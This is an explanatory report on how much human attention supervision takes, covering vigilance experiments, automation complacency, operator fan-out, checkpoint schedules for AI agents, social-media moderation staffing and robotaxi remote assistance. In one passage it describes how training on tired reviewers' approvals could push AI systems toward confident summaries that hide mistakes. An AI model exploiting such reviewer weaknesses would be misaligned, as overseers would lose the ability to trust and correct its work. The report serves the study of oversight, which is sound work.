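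Most attempts to help people find rare targets have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several, such as making people wait before they answer and showing them which parts of an image they haven't looked at. Evidence is mixed on whether a second reader helps. Becker and colleagues had more success with planted targets. They asked 102 students to search 250 displays of Ls for a letter T, which appeared in a tenth of the displays. In one condition, they mixed in 50 more displays that all contained a T. In that condition, the students found more of the real targets with no more false alarms, and searched for longer before giving up, about 3.0 seconds compared with 2.8.

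Many countries already plant fictitious weapons in airport X-ray images, mainly to train and test screeners. A company could similarly plant mistakes in an agent's logs, though supervisors would then have more to read. But in a later experiment, Becker and colleagues had people look for two letters and found that planting one did little to help them find the other. Planted mistakes would therefore prepare a supervisor mainly for the kinds of mistake that someone thought to plant.

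In an experiment with 60 people, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attributed most missed rare targets to mind wandering (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*). Planting more targets might also reduce mind wandering by giving reviewers something to find.

### Trusting a system that usually works

Unlike the watcher in the clock test, who is the only one looking for signals, the supervisor of an agent usually has other work to do and watches a system that is nearly always right. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews experiments on this situation. In a typical one, people steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automatic system checked the engine gauges, and they had to step in if it missed a fault. When the automatic system had been consistently reliable, they overlooked many of its failures.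 They did much better when its reliability varied, or when checking the gauges was their only task.

Parasuraman and Manzey call this automation complacency. It occurs when other tasks compete for the supervisor's attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and practice alone doesn't remove it. Drivers of partly automated cars have a similar problem.

However, a supervisor who checks a reliable agent less often when busy may be using attention well. Under the checkpoint formula, checks should become rarer when the agent makes fewer errors or when each check takes more away from the reviewer's other work. Complacency means checking less than the risk justifies, so an experimenter has to know how much checking would have been right in order to establish it.

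Nobody knows exactly how supervisory attention scales with the length of a deployed agent's run. Suppose an engineer reads every action on the first day and one in twenty by the tenth day. The engineer may have learned that the agent is reliable, or may have grown careless because nothing has happened yet. Total attention grows more slowly than the run in both cases, so we can't tell which is true from a record of the engineer's time. Someone would have to measure how many faults the engineer missed.

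### Supervising several systems at once

The time a supervisor saves on one agent can go to another. Researchers who study robot operators use fan-out to estimate how many systems one person can handle without leaving any waiting. Olsen and Wood (2004) developed the measure in *Fan-out: Measuring Human Control of Multiple Robots*. Neglect time is how long a system works acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the person then needs to get it going again. The formula is

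fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

An agent that works for 20 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of help takes up a fifth of its supervisor's time, so one person can look after five.

| Minutes unattended | Minutes of help | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 5 |
| 80 | 5 | 17 |
| 80 | 10 | 9 |
| 80 | 20 | 5 |

If an agent can work alone four times as long and still needs only 5 minutes of help, the fan-out more than triples. If the help also takes four times as long, perhaps because the supervisor has four times as much work to read, the fan-out returns to 5. The agent then interrupts its supervisor much less often but needs the same amount of attention per hour of operation.

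The formula assumes that agents never need help at the same time, but real requests overlap. Suppose a supervisor has five agents with the average times in the first row, but both the unattended stretches and the time spent helping vary randomly, following exponential distributions. By standard queueing theory, an agent that stops for help then waits an average of about six minutes for the supervisor. The agents work 64% of the time instead of the 80% the formula implies. The supervisor is still free for a fifth of the day, because sometimes no agent needs help.

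Experiments suggest that people need even more slack than this. In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (Cummings and Guerlain, 2007), 42 US Navy personnel redirected simulated missiles in flight, each controlling 8, 12 or 16. Performance and awareness of the situation were significantly worse with 16. Cummings and Guerlain concluded that performance drops once operators are busy more than about 70% of the time. In the queueing example, that limit allows four agents instead of five, and about 13 instead of 17 if each can work alone for 80 minutes.

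A system also waits when nobody notices that it needs help. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) added three delays to the fan-out calculation for simulated drones: the queue for the operator, the time the operator needs to reorient, and the time before the operator notices a problem. Together these delays cut the predicted number of drones per operator by up to 67%, and the delay in noticing was the largest. Even with drones that acted on their own unless the operator objected, the predicted number fell by 36%.

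A coding agent can report that it is stuck, so its supervisor should lose less time this way, but an agent that has misunderstood its task won't report the mistake. Supervisors may also take longer to reorient than they do with drones, which are all alike and have a visible position on a map. Someone who supervises five agents on five software projects has to recall a different history with each switch.

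Too little work is also a problem. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research on bored and distracted drone operators to argue that people lose the ability to engage with systems that rarely require their input. Giving a bored supervisor more agents might therefore improve attention until queues and overload make it worse.

### How often an agent should ask for confirmation

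The best interval between checks depends on what people do when they find a mistake. For *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) watched eight people use commercial agents for tasks such as booking a trip and filing invoices. Participants usually looked at the final result first. If it was wrong, they read from the beginning until they found the first bad step, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while the agent redid everything after that step. Seven of the eight disliked waiting until the end to check.

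Zhou and colleagues turned this into a model that chooses the checkpoints with the lowest expected total time. After the user has confirmed step i, the expected time to finish if the next check comes at step j is

time to confirm j + P(no error) × (best time to finish from j) + the sum, over each step m that could hold the first error, of P(first error at m) × (time to read from i + 1 to m + time to correct m + time to redo m to j + best time to finish from m − 1)

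A program works backwards from the last step and picks the best next checkpoint for every starting point. If errors are rare and all steps are alike, the best gap between checkpoints is close to the one given by the square-root rule from the cost models. It is about √(2c/(e × (d + r))) steps, where e is the error rate per step, c is the time in seconds to confirm, and d and r are the times in seconds to read and redo one step. With a 1% error rate and c, d and r equal to 10, 3 and 10 seconds, that is a check every 12 steps. As in the cost models, the number of checks grows in proportion to the length of the task.

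They then tested the schedule on 48 people from a university community, with simulated agents that filled a shopping cart, edited images or played a cooking game. The tasks had 8 to 16 steps, and at the assumed accuracy per step, the agents had about a one in three chance of finishing without an error. Every participant did each kind of task twice, once with the model's checkpoints and once with a single check at the end.

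| | Change in completion time with checkpoints |
|---|---|
| All tasks | −13.5% (from 265 to 229 seconds) |
| Shopping | −17.4% |
| Image editing | −7.5% |
| Cooking game | −15.6% |
| Error early in the task | about −29% |
| Error in the middle | about −2% |
| Error late in the task | +4.5% |

Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred the checkpoints and seven preferred to check at the end. Each confirmation took 38% less time with checkpoints, because people only had to think about the latest steps. The large gain from catching early errors agrees with Luo and Ding's tests, in which early reviews were the most worthwhile. One participant compared the agent to a new employee whose intermediate work you inspect until you trust them.

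The 36 seconds saved were mostly waiting time, though. Across both conditions, people spent about 32 seconds per task confirming and 22 seconds looking for the error, while the agent's work took the other 78% of the time. The checkpoints cut the time spent looking for the error by 17%, or about four seconds, but increased the time spent confirming. So if people can do something else while the agent works, the checkpoints may have barely reduced the supervisory attention needed, or even increased it.

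The experiment also favoured checkpoints because six of each participant's seven trials contained an error. With an agent that usually succeeds, most checks would find nothing. The model is also based on the assumption that people recognise a mistake when they look at it. In the first study, which had eight participants, people failed to identify an existing error in 5 of 40 trials, sometimes because they expected the agent to correct itself later.

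### Reviewing an agent's code

Mistakes in software can be harder to see than wrong items in a shopping cart, because software can look right and still be wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw coding agents whose work sometimes contained silent defects, which cause no obvious failure. When participants missed a defect, they had run tests and inspected the output but hadn't produced the evidence that would have exposed it, and sometimes they had misread the evidence they had. How often they caught defects varied a lot from task to task, but their confidence hardly varied.

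Running the wrong test is a different failure from the ones in vigilance experiments. Mackworth's participants knew what a skipped step looked like and would have noticed more of them if they had been less tired. A reviewer who runs the wrong test won't necessarily catch more errors by spending more time on it. Reviewers who feel equally sure about every task also find it hard to ration their attention, because they have no reason to spend longer on the one with the hidden defect.

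Professional developers also take shortcuts when they oversee software agents at work, as Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) found in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Mitchell and colleagues summarise two of these shortcuts. Developers treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and they assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. This saves a lot of reading, but it fails when the agent departs from its plan or the tests miss a fault. The study is qualitative, so it doesn't measure how often that happens.

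Dhanorkar and colleagues also complain that controlled research on oversight relies mostly on artificial checking tasks and indirect measures. This is a fair criticism of most of the experiments above, which last minutes or hours, use planted faults, and give participants nothing to lose if they miss one. The experiments establish that the share of faults caught changes with time on watch, how rare the faults are, and workload. But their percentages may not carry over to an engineer who has worked with the same agent for a month.

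### Losing the skill to supervise

Supervisors may also lose skill over months. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that designers automate the work people do badly, then ask the same people to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. Operators need practice to be able to take over, but the machine now does the work that would give them that practice. They also have to handle the hardest cases, since the machine handles the easy ones. Bainbridge therefore thought that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need a person, might require the most spending on training.

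Mitchell and colleagues apply this argument to AI agents. They claim that supervising agents is more demanding than supervising earlier software, because a person must follow a fast stream of plans, commands and results, judge each request for approval, and often do their own work at the same time. People respond, they say, by relying on quick impressions and approving requests without much thought. They also do less of the underlying work themselves, so they gradually lose the knowledge needed to judge it.

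They also describe how the problem could make itself worse. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems on what users approve, and a tired user approves confident summaries that are easy to skim. If developers treat those approvals as evidence of good work, training will produce more such summaries, and the next user will find it even harder to notice what is wrong.

Most of the remedies Mitchell and colleagues suggest require more effort from people at selected moments or keep them from doing too much of the same work. An interface could ask the user to write down a judgment before showing the agent's recommendation. It could also group related changes so that the user reviews them together. Employers could plant known errors in the agent's output and give anyone who misses them a break or more training. They could rotate staff, have them regularly do the work without AI, and make sure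 that the person who approves a result doesn't benefit from approving it. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest tracking whether people spend less time on each review while approving just as much, but they acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that an employer could misuse the data.

Mackworth's results support the proposal for breaks, and Becker and colleagues' results support planting errors, at least when the planted errors resemble real ones. The evidence that using agents makes people worse supervisors is weaker. The most relevant study that Mitchell and colleagues cite is about colonoscopy. After four Polish centres introduced AI assistance, doctors working without it found precancerous growths in 22% of patients, compared with 28% before. But the study was observational, so something else may have changed over the same months, and it measured the doctors' skill at their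 own job, not at supervising a machine. Another study recorded weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but this is little evidence that they would miss a dangerous command. The rest of Mitchell and colleagues' case relies heavily on people's own accounts of losing concentration.

Mitchell and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen. Agents are also changing too quickly for people to catch up. However, this second reason could also support the opposite view, because a rapidly improving agent may need less correction. Bainbridge might offer a better reason, which is that people who make fewer corrections get less practice at making them.

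Mitchell and colleagues also argue that better tools won't be enough. They say clearer explanations and logs would help, but people rarely read them in detail, and an explanation can make a wrong answer more persuasive. This seems right for tools that only add more to read, but it is less convincing for a test that catches the fault automatically, which doesn't depend on anyone's concentration.

If Bainbridge was right, part of supervisory attention doesn't shrink as agents improve. Suppose an engineer needs four hours of unaided practice a week to stay able to take over from an agent. That is four hours of practice per takeover if the engineer has to take over once a week, but about 200 hours if it happens once a year, and an employer will then be strongly tempted to cut the practice.

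## Review workloads in content moderation

Most experiments on supervision last minutes or hours, but social media companies have employed thousands of people for years to decide which posts to remove. The posts come mainly from people rather than AI agents, but the staffing problem is similar because there have long been too many posts for humans to review them all. TikTok removed 175 million videos worldwide in the last quarter of 2025, about 0.5% of all uploads, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. That implies about 35 billion uploads, and watching each one for 30 seconds within the quarter would take almost 600,000 full-time employees.

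### From automatic detection to audits

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms to publish moderation figures every six months. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), which covers the first half of 2025, describes roughly this process:

1. Software limits how fast accounts can act, compares new posts with known violations, and estimates how likely each post is to break a rule.
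2. If a violation is likely enough, the software removes the post or shows it to fewer people.
3. Other suspicious posts join a queue for human reviewers, along with posts that users have reported. Software ranks the queue by severity, by how fast a post is spreading and by the likelihood of a violation.
4. The author of a removed post can appeal, and so can a user who reported a post that Meta left up.
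5. Staff re-examine random samples of the decisions that software and reviewers have made.

Before Meta lets a new tool act, it runs the tool silently while people check what it would have done. X's *DSA Transparency Report* describes a similar check, in which people review each item in a test sample.

Once a reviewer has ruled against an image, software can remove every copy, so a thousand copies take no more human attention than one. Reviewers' decisions also train the AI models. Human attention can therefore grow much more slowly than the volume of content. *Trading nuance for scale*, a study of 439 million moderation decisions on eight large platforms, found that the vast majority were automatic.

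### What Meta and TikTok report

TikTok's most recent figures come from Social Media Today, a trade news site. The site's article on the previous half-year also includes an error rate.

| | Facebook, first half of 2025 | TikTok, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Removals in the EU | 23.8 million posts, excluding ads and sales listings | 104 million items |
| Share removed automatically | 81% | 94.1% |
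| Moderators for EU languages | 7,932, shared with Instagram | 3,738 |
| Reported error rate | 4.1% of automatic actions reversed, including Instagram | 2.4% of automatic decisions wrong (second half of 2025) |
| Appeals and reversals | 2.25 million appeals against removals, 35% successful | 8.4 million videos reinstated worldwide, 4.8% of removals (last quarter of 2025) |

Meta also has about 4,600 reviewers worldwide for material such as nudity, which they can judge without knowing the language. Across all platforms, users have won reversals of almost 50 million decisions in two years, about 30% of those they appealed, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

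The error rates are hard to compare. The videos that TikTok reinstated were 4.8% of its removals but only 0.02% of uploads. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) uses all content as the denominator, which gives a lower rate, and puts wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of content on Facebook and Instagram. With hundreds of billions of posts a quarter, that could still mean hundreds of millions of mistakes. Meta's 4.1% is also lower than the rate for ordinary posts, probably because it includes accounts, and software closed 105 million of those on Facebook alone. The rate for posts varies a lot by language.

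| Language | Moderators | Automatic actions on Facebook posts later reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 3,045 | 20.6% |
| Portuguese | 2,154 | 16.5% |
| German | 635 | 18.5% |
| French | 606 | 15.7% |
| Italian | 343 | 23.1% |
| English | 310 | 10.7% |
| Polish | 135 | 9.7% |
| Slovenian | 13 | 5.9% |
| Maltese | 1 | 24.7% |
| Irish | 0 | 6.3% |

Having more moderators isn't clearly associated with fewer reversals. A low reversal rate isn't necessarily good, since wrongful removals that nobody appeals may never be counted. *TikTok rolls out more European content oversight* (Kroet, 2024) reported that TikTok had no dedicated Maltese or Irish moderators in 2024.

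### Decisions per moderator per day

Platforms publish the number of posts they remove but usually not the number their staff look at, so estimating the workload takes some guesswork. In the first half of 2026, TikTok's software made 94.1% of 104 million removals without human review, which leaves 6.1 million that involved people. Spread over 3,738 moderators and about 125 working days, that is 13 removals per moderator per day, or one every 37 minutes of an eight-hour shift.

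Moderators almost certainly spend less than 37 minutes on a typical short video. They also review posts that they leave up, and the estimate of time per review depends almost entirely on how often they do so.

| Share of reviewed posts that moderators remove | Decisions per day | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 13 | 37 minutes |
| 29% | 45 | 11 minutes |
| 10% | 131 | 3.7 minutes |
| 2% | 657 | 44 seconds |

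The 29% is the share of items reported as illegal that TikTok (2024) found to break its rules or the law. The share could be very different for posts that software flagged. Every daily figure would also rise by two thirds if only 60% of moderators reviewed posts on a given day because the others were on leave, in training or doing other work. Dividing all 104 million removals by the number of moderators would give 223 a day per moderator, but that figure would mostly reflect removals by software. The same calculation isn't possible for Facebook alone because its moderators also cover Instagram.

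Paul Barrett of New York University reported in 2020 that Facebook's roughly 15,000 reviewers handled about three million posts a day, or about 200 each. Over an eight-hour day, that is about 2.4 minutes per post. If TikTok's moderators worked at the same pace, they would be removing about one in 15 of the posts they review.

### Fewer moderators for more users

TikTok reported 6,125 moderators for the EU in its first DSA report, in 2023, according to Social Media Today. The number rose slightly until mid-2024, then fell to 5,807 by the end of that year and to 26% below the 2023 level by mid-2025, according to the same outlet.

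| Date | Moderators | EU users | Users per moderator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2023 | 6,125 | 136 million | 22,000 |
| Mid-2024 | 6,354 | about 150 million | 24,000 |
| End of 2024 | 5,807 | 159 million | 27,000 |
| Mid-2025 | about 4,500 | 170 million | 38,000 |
| End of 2025 | 3,674 | 178 million | 48,000 |
| Mid-2026 | 3,738 | 189 million | 51,000 |

Over the whole period, the number of users rose by 39% while the number of moderators fell by 39%. The number of users is only a rough proxy for the amount of content, but removals are a worse one. TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) reports 27.8 million removals for the first half of 2025. The figure rose to 112 million in the second half, at least partly because TikTok counted comments for the first time, as Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* notes. Platforms' reports also varied widely before February 2026,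 when, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*, they had to start using a common format.

Meta later cut its EU moderators from about 7,700 in March 2026 to about 5,900 in its next report, a drop of 23%, according to Social Media Today. In June the company said that AI did half of its content review, according to *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026). *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (The News International, 2026), which relays a Financial Times report, describes a plan to give AI more than 90% of the review workload for certain formats by the end of the year, so the "90% of content review staff" in Hutchinson's headline is misleading.

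When AI takes over a share of the reviews, the need for staff may not fall by the same share, because some reviews take much longer than others. Suppose nine reviews in ten take 30 seconds and the tenth takes ten minutes. Handing the nine short ones to AI removes 90% of the reviews but only 31% of the working time.

Meta and TikTok cut hundreds of jobs in Ireland and Spain but also moved part of the work elsewhere (Israel, 2026, *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa*), so a lost job does not always mean that AI took over the work. Dismissed TikTok workers are fighting the cuts (Elton, 2026, *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*).

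It is unclear whether moderation quality has suffered. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) summarises a Guardian investigation in which Meta employees describe "skeleton teams" with half to two thirds of their former staff. They also say the AI systems miss nuance, especially outside English, and so remove harmless posts. Meta replied that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations. Both accounts could be true, because the average over all posts can improve while difficult cases in smaller languages get worse, and Meta reported only the average.

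### Volume, ambiguity and outside pressure

The staffing figures show that attention does not simply grow with volume. From 2023 to mid-2024, before the cuts, the number of TikTok moderators grew by 4% and the number of users by about 10%. After that, the number of moderators fell while the number of users kept growing.

Ambiguity better explains what reviewers spend their attention on. On Facebook, software made 99% of spam removals but only 15% of those for bullying and 11% of those for violence and incitement. Spam was 46% of all removals but only 1.4% of those that involved a person. Bullying, violence and hateful conduct together were 12% of all removals but half of those that involved a person. Facebook might therefore need a lot more reviewers if bullying doubled, but hardly any more if spam did.

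This doesn't explain why the number of moderators fell over time. Bullying presumably grows with the number of users, so unless the software gets better at recognising it, the ambiguous posts need proportionally more attention. TikTok's software removed 80% of violating videos in 2024, up from 62% a year earlier. But a company can also automate more by letting its software act with less confidence and accepting more mistakes. The published figures don't show how much of the increase came from this and how much from better recognition.

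The DSA has had a narrower effect. Virkkunen told the European Parliament in *Answer given by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on behalf of the European Commission* that the law doesn't prescribe how many people a platform must employ, although platforms do need qualified staff for complaints. TikTok made its deepest cuts while the law was in force. Some duties, however, do require more human attention as volume grows. People review every notice of illegal content that Facebook receives, apart from duplicates, and users sent almost 654,000 in the first half of 2025. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take 109 people working full time, and twice as many notices would need twice as many people.

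Platforms also partly control their review volume, because they write the rules. *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed*, a Danish report, cites a finding by Digitalt Ansvar that Meta cut moderation on Instagram in the EU by 74% during 2025, after changing its policies. A supervisor of AI agents could similarly reduce the review workload by redefining what counts as an error, and recorded attention would fall.

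### Ranking by expected harm and reach

With a fixed number of reviewers, the order of the queue determines what they achieve. Suppose leaving up a harmful post does 100 units of harm and removing a harmless one does 20. If p is the probability that a post is harmful, software acting alone should remove it when

p × 100 > (1 − p) × 20

which is true when p is above one sixth. A reviewer who is always right prevents whatever harm the software's choice would have caused on average. At p = 2%, the software leaves the post up and a review saves 2 units. At p = 90%, it removes the post and a review again saves 2. At one sixth, a review saves almost 17. Human attention is therefore most valuable near the point where the software would switch from one action to the other.

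A post's reach can matter more than doubt about whether it is harmful. If both kinds of harm grow in proportion to the audience, a post with a 2% chance of being harmful and ten times the usual audience is worth 20 units of review, more than the most doubtful ordinary post. This is a good reason for Meta to put fast-spreading posts near the top of its review queue.

When reviewers see only the top-ranked posts, small harms go unseen even when they add up to a large one. Say software flags 10,000 posts and reviewers have time for 1,000. If reviewing each of the top 1,000 would prevent 50 units of harm and reviewing each of the others would prevent 10, the reviewers prevent 50,000 units and leave 90,000. No other ranking would prevent more, but a threat that only its target reads may wait indefinitely. Users can appeal again if they disagree with Meta's decision to leave a post up. They did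 so almost two million times on Facebook in the first half of 2025, and Meta then removed about 10% of the posts.

Ranking doesn't help reviewers find harmful posts that the software rates as safe. Unless someone reports them, only random audits are likely to catch them. The size of an audit needn't grow with the volume of content. If 1% of decisions are wrong, a random sample of 10,000 will usually put the error rate between 0.8% and 1.2%, whether the platform makes a million decisions or a billion. But if one decision in 100,000 is catastrophically wrong, the same sample has a 90% chance of missing every such case. Audits also need to be larger if the company wants a separate error rate for each group. Sampling 10,000 decisions for every combination of 24 languages and ten kinds of violation would take 2.4 million reviews.

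### Reviewer disagreement and strain

Human reviewers are an imperfect standard for judging software. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in 2018 that Facebook's reviewers made the wrong decision in more than one in ten cases. If that is still roughly true, AI that makes 13% fewer mistakes than they do is wrong in almost 9% of cases.

Meta's report doesn't include how often two reviewers agree about the same post, and appeals are only a rough substitute. Facebook reversed 55% of appealed nudity removals but only 12% of appealed hateful conduct removals. Software made 94% of the original nudity removals, so many of those reversals were probably a person overruling the software rather than two people disagreeing. Independent dispute bodies reversed 295 of the 491 Facebook decisions they ruled on, or 60%. People appeal the decisions they think are wrong, so the rate for ordinary decisions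 must be much lower.

A second reviewer also needs the original content. The *Transparency Report* (2026) of Appeals Centre Europe, one of these dispute bodies, reports that platforms are unable or unwilling to supply it in the vast majority of disputes over suspended accounts.

The DSA figures on speed measure elapsed time, not working time. Facebook took a median of 9.2 hours to act on a notice of illegal content, but most of that may have been waiting. The median decision on an appeal took 0.9 hours.

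Strain, as well as the ordinary decline in vigilance, limits how long people can do this work. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American moderators who said the job had damaged their mental health. Meta now requires its contractors to provide a round-the-clock assistance programme and psychological support, which can include individual and group sessions. It doesn't publish a limit on hours of exposure.

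Automation could ease or worsen the strain on reviewers. Software made 77% of Facebook's removals for child sexual exploitation, so it presumably spares people some of the worst images. But it also takes away the easy, harmless part of the job, and ranking by severity puts disturbing posts first. Suppose a person can cope with two hours of disturbing material a day. If that material makes up 10% of the queue, they can work a full eight-hour shift. If it makes up half, they have to stop after four hours, and the company needs twice as many people for the same number of review hours.

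### Posts compared with an agent's actions

The sequence of automatic detection, automatic action, a ranked queue and random audits would also work for AI agents. The audit result applies to agents if the sample is random and the aim is to estimate a common error rate.

Posts are mostly separate, so a company can divide a million of them among a thousand people. But an agent's later actions often build on its earlier ones, so if ten reviewers each took a tenth of a long run, the last one might have to read the other nine tenths as well. Decisions about whole accounts are more like reviewing a long run, because the reviewer may need the account's history.

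Mistakes are also easier to repair in content moderation than in agent deployments. Facebook can restore a wrongly removed post, so it is tolerable to let software act on imperfect evidence. A person can likewise restart a stopped agent an hour later, but may not be able to recover a database the agent has deleted. Software that monitors agents should therefore stop risky actions on fairly weak evidence, although each false alarm then takes up a person's time.

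Users do much of the error detection in moderation at no cost to the company. Facebook users appealed more than two million removals in six months because they noticed their posts were gone and wanted them back. But an agent that corrupts a file in the middle of a week-long run may not affect anyone who would notice, so its operator has to pay someone to check.

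## Human attention in driver assistance and driverless fleets

A post can wait in a moderation queue for an hour, but a car at 70 mph covers 31 metres every second, so supervising a car depends on how quickly a person can respond as well as how much time they spend. Car companies use two arrangements. In driver assistance, someone in the driving seat watches the road for the whole trip. In a driverless service, nobody watches, and the car contacts remote staff when its software can't determine what to do.

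The engineering body SAE International grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must monitor it continuously and be ready to take over at any time, according to a filing by the robotaxi company Waymo (2026) with California's Public Utilities Commission. At Level 4, the car drives itself within set limits, such as one city, and must be able to come to a safe stop without a person's help.

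Level 2 requires the driver to watch for the whole drive, so driving 10,000 miles at an average of 40 mph takes 250 hours of watching, and 20,000 miles takes 500. A more reliable car doesn't reduce these hours, because the driver can't predict when it will make a mistake.

### What drivers do with their attention

Drivers give less attention than this, and still less as they get used to the system. For *Disengagement from Driving When Using Automation During a 4-Week Field Trial*, Reagan and colleagues (2021) lent cars to 20 people in Massachusetts for a month and filmed them. Ten had a Volvo that could stay in its lane and keep its distance from the car ahead. By the end of the month, these drivers were more than twice as likely as at the start to take both hands off the wheel or do something else, such as use a phone, while the system was on.

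In *A Model for Naturalistic Glance Behavior Around Tesla Autopilot Disengagements*, Morando and colleagues (2021) analysed 290 occasions when drivers switched off Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system. Drivers looked at the road less before switching it off than afterwards, and more at things unrelated to driving. Part of the difference may arise because drivers often take over when something ahead needs their attention. The month-long trial avoids that problem by following the same drivers over time, but it included only ten.

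So the required attention grows in proportion to distance, but the attention people give grows more slowly. The automation complacency seen in the laboratory experiments also occurs on public roads.

A driver who has looked away also needs time to take back control. Zhang and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* and found an average of about 2.7 seconds, with longer times for people who were holding a device or looking at another task. Many of those studies staged emergencies, whereas Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, let 26 people in a simulator take over when they felt ready. The median was about 4.6 seconds, or 6.1 seconds if they had been reading, and the slowest took almost 26 seconds. At 70 mph, a car covers about 190 metres in 6.1 seconds.

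Even after taking back the wheel, drivers in another simulator study, *Transition to Manual* (Merat et al., 2014), needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. Most of these experiments gave drivers a signal to take over, but a Level 2 car gives no signal when it fails to recognise an obstacle.

### The Tempe crash

In March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) found in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and never correctly predicted her path. The operator, whose job was to watch the road, was looking at a phone until about a second before the impact.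 Tempe police calculated that the operator had spent about a third of the drive looking down.

An attentive driver could probably have stopped in 5.6 seconds. The Board named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, but also blamed Uber's poor oversight of its operators. Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. It relied on that person for an hour of attention per hour of driving, but seldom checked the cabin camera recordings to see whether they were paying attention. When Uber resumed testing later that year, it put two people in each car, which doubled the human attention per mile.

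### Disengagement reports

California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report disengagements, which are occasions when the software fails or a test driver has to take control for safety. These are the figures for Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project:

| Reporting year | Test miles in California | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 424,000 | 341 | 1,200 |
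| 2016 | 636,000 | 124 | 5,100 |
| 2018 | 1.27 million | 114 | 11,200 |
| 2020 | 629,000 | 21 | 29,900 |
| 2021 | 2.33 million | 292 | 8,000 |

Interventions per mile fell by a factor of 24 in five years, but supervisory attention per mile hardly changed, because a test driver still had to watch the road even when there was nothing to correct. Attention fell only when Waymo removed the driver. Intervention counts are therefore a poor measure of attention, as they were for Claude Code users who approved fewer actions but interrupted more often.

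The disengagement rate is also a poor measure of safety. It more than tripled between 2020 and 2021, but the software probably didn't get three times worse. A company that moves its tests from quiet suburbs to the middle of San Francisco will report more disengagements with the same car. Companies also have some discretion over which takeovers count as necessary for safety, and one that tells its drivers to intervene early will look worse than one that tells them to wait. Most seriously, a test driver who is looking at a phone doesn't intervene, so inattention lowers the rate while raising the risk of a crash.

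Once a car has no driver, nobody is there to disengage the software. The nearest equivalent is a request to remote staff, which these reports don't include.

### How many cars one remote worker serves

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote staff. All seven refused to disclose how often those staff help the cars, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the report his office later published. Waymo did disclose its staffing in a letter included in the published replies, which open with Aurora's (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). As of 17 February, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles that drove more than four million miles a week. It gave the same figures in *Advice, not control* (2026).

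Dividing 3,000 vehicles by 70 people on duty gives 43 vehicles per person, but this includes parked and charging cars. Four million miles a week is about 24,000 miles an hour. If a moving robotaxi averages 15 mph, an average of about 1,600 cars are moving at once, or 23 per person on duty. Keeping 70 people on duty around the clock takes about 290 full-time workers, before accounting for holidays and breaks.

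Calculating attention per mile doesn't require estimating the vehicles' speed. Seventy people on duty at all times provide 11,760 hours a week, or about 11 seconds per mile, including time spent waiting for requests. A person driving at 15 mph spends 240 seconds on each mile.

How often the cars request help is less clear. Waymo says that requests don't grow in proportion to mileage and that better software has "materially reduced" the number per mile, but it gives no figures. The number of agents gives only a loose upper limit on the rate. If each answer took 30 seconds and every agent were always busy, the agents could answer one request for every 2.8 miles the fleet drives. The true rate is presumably much lower. Waymo also says that agents answer in "a matter of seconds" on average, and that the car resolves the vast majority of requests itself before a person replies.

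Cruise, a General Motors company that has since closed its robotaxi service, disclosed more in 2023, when it told CNBC that its cars started a remote session every four to five miles and received assistance 2–4% of the time. It had about one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars. If a car needs help 3% of the time, the theoretical maximum fan-out is 33, well above Cruise's ratio. Cruise's assistants would have been busy between 30% and 80% of the time. It is probably fairer to compare Cruise's 15 to 20 with 23 than with Waymo's 43.

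These ratios cover remote advice only. An agent might confirm that a junction is clear or suggest a path around an obstacle, and the car's software decides whether to follow the suggestion. Remote driving, in which a person controls the car directly, is rare. Tesla lets its staff steer a car at up to 10 mph as a last resort. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, which it had never used outside training.

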